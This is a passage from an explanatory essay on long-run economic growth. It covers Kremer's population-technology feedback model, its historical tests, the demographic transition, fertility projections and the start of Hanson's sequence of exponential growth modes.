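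Dividing the equation by A shows that technology grows at the rate g·p/A^(1−φ). Now suppose that φ is below 1 and that population grows at a constant rate n, whatever happens to output. The growth rate of technology can be steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at n, and the bottom grows at 1−φ times the growth rate of A. Hence

growth rate of A = n/(1−φ)

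With population growing at 1% a year, technology grows at 1% a year if φ = 0 and at 2% if φ = 0.5. If population stops growing, people continue to invent things, but technology's growth rate falls towards zero. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research within the economy generates the growth, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the theory takes as given. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, explains that in models based on nonrival ideas, population size generally affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income. It affects the growth rate when φ = 1 and the level when φ is below 1.

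### Why the acceleration survives

Jones's equation might seem to rule out hyperbolic growth, since it yields steady growth from a steadily growing population. But in Kremer's model population does not grow at a constant rate. It follows technology. Putting the new research equation into the Malthusian half of the model gives

(dp/dt)/p = g·p·A^(φ−1)/(1−α)

At the income ȳ, A is proportional to p^(1−α). Replacing A shows that the growth rate of population is proportional to

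p^(1−(1−α)(1−φ))

The exponent here is s in the general hyperbolic equation. It equals 1 when φ = 1, as before, and 2/3 when φ = 0 and α = 2/3. In the second case, population growth therefore still accelerates and the curve still ends in a singularity.

The table shows what happens while technology doubles. Both columns use φ = 0 and α = 2/3 and differ only in what determines population.

| While technology doubles | Population follows output | Population grows at a constant rate |
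|---|---|---|
| Population | × 8 | × 2 |
| New technology per year | × 8 | × 2 |
| Growth rate of technology | × 4 | unchanged |

In the Malthusian case, growth accelerates because the number of inventors rises much faster than the difficulty of inventing. This depends on higher output increasing the population. Once families no longer respond to higher output by having more surviving children, the two changes cancel out, and the same research equation produces steady exponential growth.

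### Which value of φ fits history

Von Foerster's k equals 1/s, so his fit can be used to estimate φ in Kremer's model. If α = 2/3, then φ = 0 implies a k of 1.5. The fitted value was 0.99, which corresponds to a φ of about 1.03. Matching the population record therefore seems to require the value of φ that Jones considered inconsistent with modern growth.

Kremer found a way to reconcile them by letting research rise more or less than in proportion to population:

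dA/dt = g·p^ψ·A^φ

ψ is above 1 if people in a larger population can specialise more and learn from more colleagues, as Kuznets argued from the concentration of innovation in cities, and below 1 if they waste effort duplicating inventions. The exponent s becomes ψ − (1−α)(1−φ), and steady modern productivity growth becomes ψn/(1−φ). Kremer required s to be 1 and assumed modern productivity growth of 2% a year with population growth of 1%. With α = 2/3, these conditions give φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5, so doubling the population multiplies new inventions by about 2.3.

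With two free exponents, the model can fit the ancient population record even if population has no effect on technology. If ψ = 0 and φ = 4, technology's growth depends only on its existing level, and population merely follows. Kremer rejects this version because technology roughly doubled in the postwar decades, which under these values would have made its growth rate eight times as high. Growth in income per head actually rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century and by at most another 1.5 percentage points in the twentieth. The same reasoning counts against any φ above 1. If φ is 1 or less, fitting the population record requires ψ to be about 1 or more, so invention must have risen at least roughly in proportion to population.

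Later measurements fit Kremer's compromise less well. He had assumed that modern research effort grows only as fast as population, but it has grown much faster because a rising share of people work in research. Jones reports work with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb that compares productivity growth with the number of researchers. For the whole US economy, with ψ = 1, it implies a φ of about −2. The value varies widely among individual technologies. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period studied as in the early 1970s, but chip density was growing at 35% a year, so φ for chips is still about 0.8.

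If φ = −2 had applied throughout history, with α = 2/3 and ψ = 1, s would have been zero, and population would have grown exponentially even under Malthusian conditions. Changing ψ would leave s at zero, because the US figures determine only the ratio of 1−φ to ψ. A smaller land share would raise s. In Kremer's version with capital, s = 1 − (land's share of output) × (1−φ), so a land share of one tenth gives s = 0.7. But land probably earned more than a tenth of output in most farming societies.

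Perhaps φ was higher in the past, when inventors had more easy discoveries left to make. Kremer doubted that one invention had become less likely to lead to another, since systematic science has largely replaced tinkering. The modern estimate of φ may also be too low, because counts of researchers leave out people like Simon's drywaller. Those counts may therefore overstate how much total inventive effort has grown, and so how much harder ideas have become to find.

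## Tests of the theory on long time series and isolated societies

Kremer tested his theory by checking whether world population had grown faster as it became larger, and whether the larger of several societies with no contact with one another had developed better technology.

### A million years of population growth

Kremer took estimates of world population for 38 dates, from one million BCE, when *Homo erectus* already made tools, to 1990. He worked out the average growth rate in each of the 37 periods between them and fitted a straight line by least squares:

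growth rate (% a year) = constant + slope × population at the start of the period (billions)

If technology improves at a steady pace regardless of population, the slope should be zero and the constant positive. Kremer's simple model implies a positive slope and a constant of zero. The fitted slope was 0.524, twenty times its standard error, and the constant was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year, similar to the increase on the 1960 doomsday curve. The line accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

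The table gives some of Kremer's figures. The last column is the growth rate that the slope alone would produce.

| Start of period | Population | Estimated growth, per year | 0.524% × population in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 0.00007% |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 5000 BCE | 5 million | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 million | 0.14% | 0.03% |
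| 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1300 | 360 million | −0.03% | 0.19% |
| 1850 | 1.2 billion | 0.40% | 0.63% |
| 1950 | 2.5 billion | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The fitted line is roughly right for modern times but badly wrong for some ancient periods. Around 5000 BCE, population grew about 13 times as fast as the slope implies. Such misses hardly affect the fit, because least squares measures errors in percentage points, and 0.03 of a point is tiny beside modern growth rates. Eight of the 37 periods begin in 1900 or later, and they supply about three quarters of the variation. Kremer defends this weighting on the grounds that the ancient rates, though not known precisely, were certainly minute. That is a good reason to believe that growth sped up, but a weaker reason to believe that it rose in proportion to population.

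The slope changed little when Kremer used only the period after 200 BCE (0.537) or gave long periods more weight (0.504), although the weighted line accounted for only 62% of the variation. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. When he let the growth rate vary as a power of population, the exponent (s in the general hyperbolic equation) was between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on the weighting and the end date. He advised readers to treat those figures with caution. Two quantities that both rise for a long time can correlate by chance, so he also tested whether departures from the line tend to die away, as they should if the relationship is real. They did, but the test statistic (−4.25) only just passed the strictest usual threshold (−4.23).

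If the pattern held only after 1800, it would be evidence about industrialisation rather than about a feedback thousands of years old. Kremer reports that average population growth rose from less than 0.00073% a year before 10,000 BCE to 0.037% between then and the year 1, and to 0.073% between the years 1 and 1600. But by his figures, the average population was about 13 times as large in the last period as in the one before, while growth only doubled. This suggests an s well below 1 for farming societies, though plagues and conquests also held growth down after the year 1. Kremer's tests found no break at 1800 in the full series, but they did find one when he ended the series in 1960.

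Random errors in the ancient figures should have hidden the tendency of larger populations to grow faster, rather than created it. If a historian's population estimate for one date is too low, growth over the following period looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. Systematic errors are more worrying. Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, considers the pre-industrial estimates so unreliable that a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits them at least as well as a long acceleration.

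Even a perfect population series would not establish what caused the growth. Kremer admits that some other quantities that grow exponentially over time could replace population in the regression, though he could think of few economic ones. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, points out that human brain volume also grew from about 900 to 1,350 cubic centimetres over the million years Kremer studied. In Collins's model, a larger population produces more useful mutations as well as more ideas, which adds a second feedback loop to Kremer's. Bigger brains might explain some of the acceleration before farming, but not the acceleration that followed.

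As a precedent for a singularity, the time series shows that growth can accelerate over a very long period, but not that it will keep accelerating. The same caution applies to the median year of 2047 that Roodman (2026) derives from world output.

### Isolation after the last ice age

Kremer needed societies that had been cut off from one another, because inventions spread through contact. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer treats this separation as a natural experiment. He assumes that all five regions began with similar technology and population density, so those with more land had more people and more potential inventors. That advantage could then build up for more than 11,000 years until 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

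| Region | Land, million km² | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | Hunting and gathering, without those tools |
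| Flinders Island | 0.00068 | None | 0 | Inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after isolation |

The ranking by technology matches the ranking by land. If every order were equally likely, the chance of a match would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 for all five. Density fits slightly less well, because the range for Tasmania includes the Australian figure. Kremer replies that more than half of Australia is desert. He adds that Britain and Japan fell behind the mainland after rising seas cut them off from it, and stayed behind until immigrants brought newer technology.

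This comparison has an advantage over the time series, because anything that changed over time in every region, such as the climate or human biology, cannot easily explain why the regions ended up so different. But the odds of 1 in 120 exclude only chance, not other consequences of having more land, and five cases are too few to separate one consequence from another.

Kremer also compared the sizes of the differences with his model. Dividing his population curve by land area T gives the density d after t years:

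1/d = 1/d₀ − cTt

Here d₀ is the starting density, about 0.031 people per square kilometre, and c is the growth rate per head of population, which the regression slope measures. Kremer chose c to give the Old World its actual density in 1500. The equation then gives 0.034 for Australia and 0.031 for Tasmania. It correctly predicts that both stayed almost as empty as they began, because growth hardly speeds up in a small region. For the Americas it gives 0.056, less than a sixth of the estimated density.

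The larger problem is that the required c, 3.35% a year per billion people, is more than six times the slope of the regression. With the regression slope, the Old World would have had about 3 million people in 1500 instead of 407 million, but with the higher value its population would have become infinite around 1573. Kremer suspects that the estimate for 10,000 BCE is too low. Treating the world as one region with 10 million people at that date lowers c to 0.85%, but the curve still reaches infinity in the 1770s. The demographic transition came too late to prevent either singularity. The isolated regions are some evidence that more people meant faster progress, but the simple model Kremer fitted to them is useless for dating a singularity.

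### Wild species, crowding and income

The most serious rival explanation for the ranking is biological geography. The geographer Jared Diamond argued in 1997 that societies in regions with many wild plants and animals suitable for domestication took up farming earlier, and that farming could then support people who did other work, such as writing and science. A larger landmass tends to contain more such species, so its people could have developed more advanced technology even if the number of inventors made no difference.

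Kremer had assumed that better technology makes a population larger but not richer. Ashraf and Galor (2011) used Diamond's argument to test this half of the theory in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*. A correlation between technology and population would not have been enough to test it, because population might have caused the technology. Ashraf and Galor therefore used the number of domesticable species native to each region to predict when farming began, and used that date as a measure of later technology.

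Countries with better technology or more productive land had denser populations in the years 1, 1000 and 1500, but not significantly higher incomes per head. The estimated effects on income were about a tenth as large as those on density. Where technology had improved more between 1000 BCE and the year 1, density rose more over the next thousand years, but income hardly changed.

This is good evidence for the Malthusian half of the feedback loop, but it doesn't help establish whether more people produce more ideas. It is relevant to a future singularity only if higher output still leads to larger families.

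### Toolkits in small societies

Anthropologists have tested the other half of the theory, the effect of population on technology, by counting tools. Much of this work began with a model of Tasmania that Joseph Henrich published in 2004. In his model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member, and most learners fall short. A large population will probably include someone who equals or surpasses that person, but a small one may not, so its skills decline over the generations. In Kremer's theory, small populations invent slowly, and Henrich's model adds that they can lose skills they already had. Kremer knew that the Tasmanians had stopped making bone tools, but he thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole.

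Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the Tasmanian example. Bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and these were easier to make than the baskets and seaworthy bark canoes they kept making. In a companion review, *The empirical case against the "demographic turn" in Palaeolithic archaeology*, Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) compare the tools that five Aboriginal groups used to get food. The Tasmanians and the Tiwi each had 11 kinds, the people of Groote Eylandt 13, the Pitapita 15 and the Arrernte 16. Collard and colleagues conclude that Tasmania was at the low end but not an outlier.

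However, the Tiwi and the people of Groote Eylandt also lived on islands. The tools of the two mainland groups, the Pitapita and the Arrernte, had 63 and 42 parts in total, compared with 15 for the Tasmanians. The gap on which Kremer's argument depends remains, but it is much smaller than the "hundreds" of extra mainland tools Henrich had claimed.

Wider surveys give different results for food-producing societies and hunter-gatherers. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, studied fishing and shellfish-gathering tools in ten Pacific societies and found simpler tools on islands with fewer people. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the same relationship among 40 farming and herding groups, even after allowing for the risk of food shortage. But all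 six of the hunter-gatherer studies in the 2016 review, including one of 85 groups in western North America, found no independent effect of population. Most linked complex tools to environmental risk instead, perhaps because people who may run out of food need more specialised equipment.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that these studies should have counted everyone who shared information, not just the members of each group, since hunter-gatherers in western North America traded baskets, bows and obsidian over long distances. Kremer's theory also depends on how many people share information, so a census of each group is a poor test of it too. The reply is sound, but the theory remains untested among hunter-gatherers until someone measures how much contact they had. Pacific islands are a better test because wide stretches of sea separate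 them, and results there mostly favour an effect of population. Read (2012) disagrees in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, after analysing data from Oceania, Tasmania and the Arctic.

Vaesen and colleagues also object that larger societies have more specialists, who could produce complex tools even if the copying model were wrong. The objection applies to Henrich's model but hardly to Kremer's, since specialisation is one way a larger population might invent more.

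Laboratory experiments have given mixed results. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger groups became better at tasks such as tying knots and solving jigsaw puzzles. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, volunteers built paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Flight distances improved over the generations only when people saw a single predecessor's plane, possibly because several planes were too much to remember.

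The island studies are the best independent support for Kremer's idea, but they count the tools people had at one date, while acceleration depends on how fast technology improves. If small islands had simple tools mainly because skills were lost when the people who had them died, the advantage of a larger population should shrink once people can write instructions down. A world of billions would then gain much less from further population growth than an island of a few thousand did.

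## How the demographic transition broke the curve

Von Foerster and his coauthors fitted their equation to population estimates from before 1960, so every later count tests their forecast. The table compares their formula, N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99, with United Nations estimates. The formula's figures are for 1 January and the UN's are for 1 July, a difference that matters only in the last rows. Each growth rate is the yearly average from that row's date to the next.

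| Year | Formula, billions | Observed, billions | Formula's growth | Observed growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | | |

For three decades the formula's figures were too low. *Science* published two progress reports, James Serrin's *Is "Doomsday" on Target?* in July 1975 and Umpleby's *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in September 1987, and both found the population ahead of the curve. Compared on the same day of the year, the actual population was about 12% above the formula in 1975 and about 7% above it in 1987. The formula caught up around the end of 1993, when both figures were close to 5.6 billion. The date MacEachern gave Gibbs for the start of the formula's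 failure is therefore when its figures went from too low to too high.

Growth rates show the break about twenty years earlier. By Kremer's figures, population grew by 1.8% a year in the 1950s, 2.0% in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s. The formula's average rates for the same decades were 1.4%, 1.6%, 1.9% and 2.4%. Population was still above the formula's prediction in 1987 only because of the lead it had built up by the mid-1970s.

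A later doomsday date would not make the equation fit, because the equation ties the growth rate to the size of the population, whatever the year. For 8.3 billion people it gives growth of about 4.5% a year, while the UN-based figure for 2026 in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) is 0.83%.

### Deaths fell first

Population stopped following the hyperbolic curve because of a change demographers call the demographic transition. In most societies before about 1800, birth and death rates were both high and nearly equal, so population grew slowly. Death rates fell first, as food, sanitation and medicine improved. Couples kept having large families for some decades, so births far outnumbered deaths. Then birth rates fell too, and growth slowed.

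In much of Europe, the demographic transition took a century or more. After the Second World War, antibiotics, vaccines and insecticides reached many poorer countries at nearly the same time, so these countries entered the phase of rapid growth together. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) puts the world birth rate at 3.78 births per 100 people in 1950 and 1.71 in 2025. Growth rates at the time imply that annual deaths fell from about 2 per 100 people to a little under 1. Fertility, the average number of births per woman, fell from over five in the 1960s to about 2.25 in 2023, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*.

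Death rates fell before birth rates did, which explains why population ran ahead of the formula before falling behind it. The extra growth of the 1960s came from the fall in death rates. At the birth rate of 1950, population could not have grown by more than 3.78% a year even if nobody had died, and the formula's growth rate passes that limit in 2000. Serrin and Umpleby found that the curve agreed well with population, but they were comparing it with an early stage of the transition, so the agreement was poor evidence that the feedback still worked.

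In *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026), Birchenall warns about exceptional circumstances. The warning applies well to the 1950s, when death rates had fallen in most of the world but birth rates had not.

### Why families became smaller

One explanation for the fall in births is that more children survive. If a third of children die before adulthood, a couple needs three births on average to raise two adults, but if nearly all survive, two births are enough. Better survival doesn't explain why many couples now raise fewer adults than their ancestors did, because the couple in this example raises two either way.

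Other explanations concern the cost of raising children, and Kremer cites several economists who worked on them. When wages rise, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children, especially if women's wages rise relative to men's. Schooling makes each child more expensive and delays when children start earning. Parents who no longer depend on their children in old age also have one less reason to have many.

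Contraception lets couples have the number of children they want, as the Nova Scotian mother who wrote to von Foerster in 1960 had hoped, but it does not explain why they want fewer. French families were already shrinking around 1800, long before modern contraceptives existed.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick doubt that any of the usual explanations can account for the decline in fertility in recent decades. Their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), describes a statistical model of fertility in 236 countries since 1950. In the model, trends specific to each country now drive the decline; 219 of these trends point downwards, and none is levelling off. Fertility has fallen most in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, although theories based on high wages and long schooling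 would predict that it would fall last in these groups.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Because children come in whole numbers, small changes in behaviour then have large effects on the average. Suppose 10% of women have no children, 60% have two and 30% have three, for an average of 2.1. If childlessness rises to 20% and the share with three children falls to 20%, the average falls to 1.8, although most women still have two. The arithmetic is sound, but "modernity" is such a broad cause that it would be hard to find a country where the conjecture fails.

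### Models in which the feedback ends itself

In the fuller version of his model, Kremer lets population grow at a rate n(y) that depends on income per head, y, instead of adjusting at once to any rise in output. At very low incomes, deaths outnumber births, so n is negative. As income rises, n reaches zero at the steady income ȳ, peaks at a higher income y*, and then declines as richer parents have fewer children. Kremer took this humped shape from surveys of the evidence and from existing theories of the family.

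Since y = A·p^(α−1), income per head grows at the rate

growth of y = growth of technology − (1−α)·n(y)

Technology grows at the rate g·p, as before. Income can therefore stay constant only if

n(y) = g·p/(1−α)

The right-hand side, g·p/(1−α), rises with population. Population must then grow faster to hold income steady, but it grows faster only when income is higher, so people become slightly richer over the centuries. Eventually g·p/(1−α) exceeds n(y*), the fastest population growth that any level of income produces. From then on, population cannot keep up with technology, so income rises faster and passes y*, after which population growth falls.

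Kremer's regression gives a rough date for this turning point. Its slope, 0.524% a year per billion people, is an estimate of g/(1−α). If population can grow by at most 2% a year, it falls behind technology once there are more than about 3.8 billion people, which the world reached in the early 1970s. The match with the actual peak in growth is less impressive than it looks because the slope depends heavily on the same postwar figures.

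The economists Oded Galor and David Weil went further in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000) by deriving the fall in fertility from parents' choices. Each parent in their model has one unit of time and must first work long enough to buy the necessities of life. While people are poor, all the remaining time goes to raising children. Higher wages shorten the necessary work, so families grow with income, as Malthus supposed. Once parents are well above subsistence, they spend a fixed share γ of their time on children. If basic care takes b units of time per child and education takes e, then

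number of children = γ/(b + e)

Each child in the model has a single parent, so one child per parent keeps the population constant. With γ = 0.3 and b = 0.15, parents who provide no education have two children each, and the population doubles every generation. If education takes another 0.15 units per child, they have one child each, and the population stops growing.

Parents choose more education for their children when technology is changing quickly, because educated people adapt better to new methods. Technology changes faster when the population is larger and better educated. A growing population therefore eventually produces technical change fast enough to make schooling worthwhile, and parents respond by having fewer, better-educated children. After that, technology can keep improving because people are better educated, even if the population hardly grows.

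In Kremer's model fertility falls because income rises, while in Galor and Weil's it falls because technical change speeds up. Galor and Weil's model fits better with falling fertility in countries that are still poor, since new technology can raise the value of schooling before it makes parents rich. But it does not easily explain an especially steep fall among the least educated. Kremer's model was published in 1993 and Galor and Weil's in 2000, when fertility had already fallen and any theory of long-run growth had to end with smaller families, so that ending does not test either model.

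### What happened to the extra output

People still invent things, and inventions still raise output, but higher output no longer leads to more people. In a rich country today, doubling output roughly doubles income per head and may even reduce the number of births.

Without that step, Kremer's equations no longer produce a singularity. Technology may keep improving, but the number of inventors now depends on other things, such as how many people go to university.

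The record of the leading economies fits this account fairly well. Output per head in the United States, the usual measure of growth at the technological frontier, has risen by about 2% a year for around 150 years. Growth per head accelerated in the nineteenth century, when technology began to advance faster than population grew. Since then, output per head has followed an exponential quite closely, through electrification, two world wars and the spread of computers.

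The growth rate of total output is roughly population growth plus growth in output per head. If output per head grows at 2%, a fall in population growth from 2% to 0.8% lowers total growth from about 4% to 2.8%. World output growth has therefore slowed proportionally less than world population growth. For the same reason, part of the apparent acceleration in world output up to the 1960s came from the population boom.

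Steady growth per head counts against a theory in which output accelerates regardless of population. It doesn't prove that Kremer was right about the earlier centuries, because growth would also be steady if the Industrial Revolution had been a single jump to a faster exponential, with no feedback before it.

### When population will peak

Yakovenko accepts that the hyperbola has failed but thinks that a small correction can save it. He fits a curve to data since 1700 that soon becomes almost exactly hyperbolic and has its singularity in 2030. He then replaces the time left, 2030 − t, with a square root that can never be zero:

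N = 263 billion/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

The old hyperbola divides a constant by the number of years left until 2030. Yakovenko instead divides it by the square root of that number squared plus 32 squared. Long before 2030 the added term makes little difference, and the curve stays close to the hyperbola. In 2030 the square root is 32, so population peaks at about 8.2 billion instead of becoming infinite. Yakovenko suggests that the hyperbola had to fail once the time scale of growth approached a human lifetime. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier made a similar correction to the number of people added each year, so that population levels off without falling. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's curve because it has yearly additions peak at the singular date, when they had already peaked by 2000, decades earlier.

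Yakovenko's own curve also gets the timing wrong. It puts the fastest percentage growth in 1998, at about 1.6% a year, but the actual peak was about 2%, in the 1960s. The curve is also symmetrical, so population would have to fall after 2030 as fast as it rose before, reaching 5.8 billion by 2062. That is an average loss of 75 million people a year, more than now die from all causes, so births would have to almost stop or deaths rise steeply. The predicted maximum of 8.23 billion is already below the UN figure of 8.30 billion for July 2026. Yakovenko used the World Bank's slightly lower estimates and cautions that his fit need not apply to the UN's, but a forecast of the peak should hold for either set of estimates.

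Demographers project births and deaths separately, and they expect a later peak. Their projections include population momentum, which means births can exceed deaths for decades after fertility falls to the replacement level, because past growth left many young adults. The replacement level is the fertility at which each generation just replaces itself, about 2.1 births per woman where few children die and slightly more for the world as a whole.

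The latest UN projections, from July 2024, show world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). China's population is projected to fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100. But the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that the combined population of nine countries, including Angola, Niger and Somalia, will double between 2024 and 2054.

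*Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak three decades sooner, in 2056. Red Star News (红星新闻, *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*, 2026) puts their estimates at 9.0 billion people for the peak and about 2.2 births per woman or lower for current fertility. They conclude that humanity is probably below replacement for the first time in its history. The UN's fertility estimate, about 2.25, is just above replacement.

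A difference this small is within the uncertainty of the data, since many countries record births poorly. *Demographic winter is coming*, in The Pennsylvania Gazette, reports that Fernández-Villaverde thinks UN fertility estimates are too high in many places. He had earlier told Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that the fall below replacement came in 2023. Fertility is clearly falling, though the exact year it crossed that threshold is doubtful. Population growth reaches zero this century whether the peak is 9 billion or 10.3 billion, while on the 1960 curve it would be close to infinite by now.

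### Fewer people, fewer ideas

If more people produce more ideas, a shrinking population should produce fewer. Kremer's general model implies that steady growth depends on population growth. With the exponents he chose to match both ancient and modern growth, income per head grows in the long run at 5/3 the rate of population growth, which is about 1.7% a year if population grows by 1% a year and zero if population is constant.

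Jones worked out the case of a falling population in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). Suppose technology now improves at a rate r and population shrinks at a steady rate η. If each person's research always raises technology by the same percentage (φ = 1), the growth rate of technology shrinks along with the population. All its future growth then adds up to a finite amount, and technology can never exceed e^(r/η) times its present level. If ideas get harder to find (φ below 1), the limit is

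[1 + (1−φ)·r/η]^(1/(1−φ))

times the present level. With technology improving at 1% a year and population shrinking at 0.5%, technology can rise by a factor of 7.4 if φ = 1, 3 if φ = 0 and only 1.9 if φ = −2, the value that Jones and his coauthors estimated for the US economy. The hyperbola fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time. With a shrinking population, even an infinite time has room for only a few.

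Jones's result applies over centuries, because a population shrinking by 0.5% a year takes 139 years to halve. It also assumes that research needs people, which AI may change. A rising share of people working in research could delay the end of growth, though that share cannot exceed 100%. Geruso and Spears similarly argue that depopulation is a larger problem than the cost of pensions, because fewer people means fewer contributors to knowledge.

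Acemoglu and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion from the past seventy years. They compared countries' birth rates in 1950 with their economic growth from 1970 to 2020, allowing for initial income and the numbers of younger and older workers. One fewer birth per 100 people a year was associated with about 27% more output per working-age adult by 2020, or about half a percentage point more growth a year. Total output was no lower. Lower birth rates were also associated with higher wages across local labour markets in the United States.

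The estimated effect on countries' total output is almost exactly zero, but the data are also consistent with an effect of up to about 25% in either direction. The result for output per worker is clearer. More schooling, more women in paid work and the move out of farming did not explain it, though other differences between countries that had high and low birth rates in 1950 might.

Acemoglu and colleagues think a shortage of young workers leads firms to develop and adopt labour-saving technology. Places with lower birth rates produced more labour-saving patents and shifted towards high-tech industry. Countries with lower birth rates also accumulated more capital. This resembles Boserup's view that need drives invention, though in her account the need came from a shortage of food.

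Deaths in the Second World War help separate the effects of a population's age from those of its size. Civilian deaths reduced populations without much changing their age structure, while military deaths were mainly of young men. Countries with more military deaths later had higher output per worker, but countries with more war deaths in total had lower output per worker. The scarcity of young workers seems to have raised output per worker, rather than the smaller population itself.

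These findings are good evidence against the fear that low birth rates must soon make countries poorer. They do little to weaken Jones's argument, because a country with few young workers, like Belgium in Kremer's example, can use methods developed anywhere. Between 1950 and 2020 world population rose from 2.5 billion to 7.9 billion, and every country in the comparison could use the inventions of that growing population. Jones's prediction concerns a shrinking world population, which on either projection is still at least thirty years away.

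## Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Population stopped being a good guide to how much people could produce once higher output no longer led to more people. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Hanson (1998) therefore modelled world product rather than population. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, he was the first to study output over such a long span.

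Hanson also replaced the single accelerating curve with a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which world product grows exponentially at one characteristic rate. This combined two existing ideas: historians often divided the past into hunting, farming and industry, and economists usually described growth within one period as exponential. Growth speeds up when a faster mode overtakes a slower one. A century of steady growth is evidence against a hyperbola, but it is normal in the middle of a mode and is no evidence against another jump to a faster one.

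The numbers changed as Hanson revised the paper. He announced early results on 5 June 1998 in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, dated the paper's first version 11 September, and revised it several times in 2000. The revision of 3 May 2000 contains the two models, their fits and forecasts, and a check against the twentieth century.

### Two ways to join exponentials

Hanson used 54 estimates of world product between two million BCE and 2000. Most came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who combined population figures with rough estimates of income per head, as he explains in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014). Hanson substituted newer population estimates for dates before 10,000 BCE.

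The simpler model adds four exponentials:

world product = A₁e^(g₁t) + A₂e^(g₂t) + A₃e^(g₃t) + A₄e^(g₄t)

Each A is a starting size and each g is a growth rate. A term that starts tiny but grows fast makes no visible difference for a long time and then overtakes the rest. The fitted terms double every 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 860-year term became the largest in 4700 BCE, the 58-year term in 1730 and the 15-year term in 1903. Hanson identified the 230,000-year term with hunting, the 860-year term with farming and the 15-year term with industry. He had trouble interpreting the 58-year term, which seemed only to slow the change from farming to industry.

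His other model needs no such term, because it lets some transitions be sharper than others. It joins an old mode x to a new mode y with what economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the ordinary sum. Whatever the value of a, the growth rate of C is an average of the growth rates of x and y, weighted by x^a and y^a. If a is large, the bigger mode gets nearly all the weight, and growth switches quickly from one rate to the other. If a is close to zero, the weights stay similar even when one mode is many times bigger, and the change drags on. (Hanson wrote that the two growth rates add together when a is zero, but the formula gives their average.)

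The CES model needs only three modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest | Doublings of world product | Speed-up over the previous mode | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | from the start, 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 | | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 246 times | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | 144 times | 0.094 |

With a = 0.094, the growth rate takes about 430 years to go from 10% to 90% of the way between farming's rate and industry's. With a = 1, it would take 40 years. Hanson interpreted a value above 1 as a sign that two modes compete, as farmers and hunters did for land and labour. A value below 1 suggests that they help each other. For example, better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming.

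The March 2000 version started the industrial mode in 2019, which the programmer Hal Finney found odd. In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Finney (2000) asked whether the world could really still be producing more from agriculture than from industry. In May, Hanson conceded that the "old" mode would have to include much of the economy outside farming. He suggested that the new mode might be the spread of knowledge among networks of specialists. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took roughly a century to double. He called this weak evidence, but it is an example of the small activity that both models require, one that grows for generations at about the rate the whole economy later reaches.

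### How well the models fit

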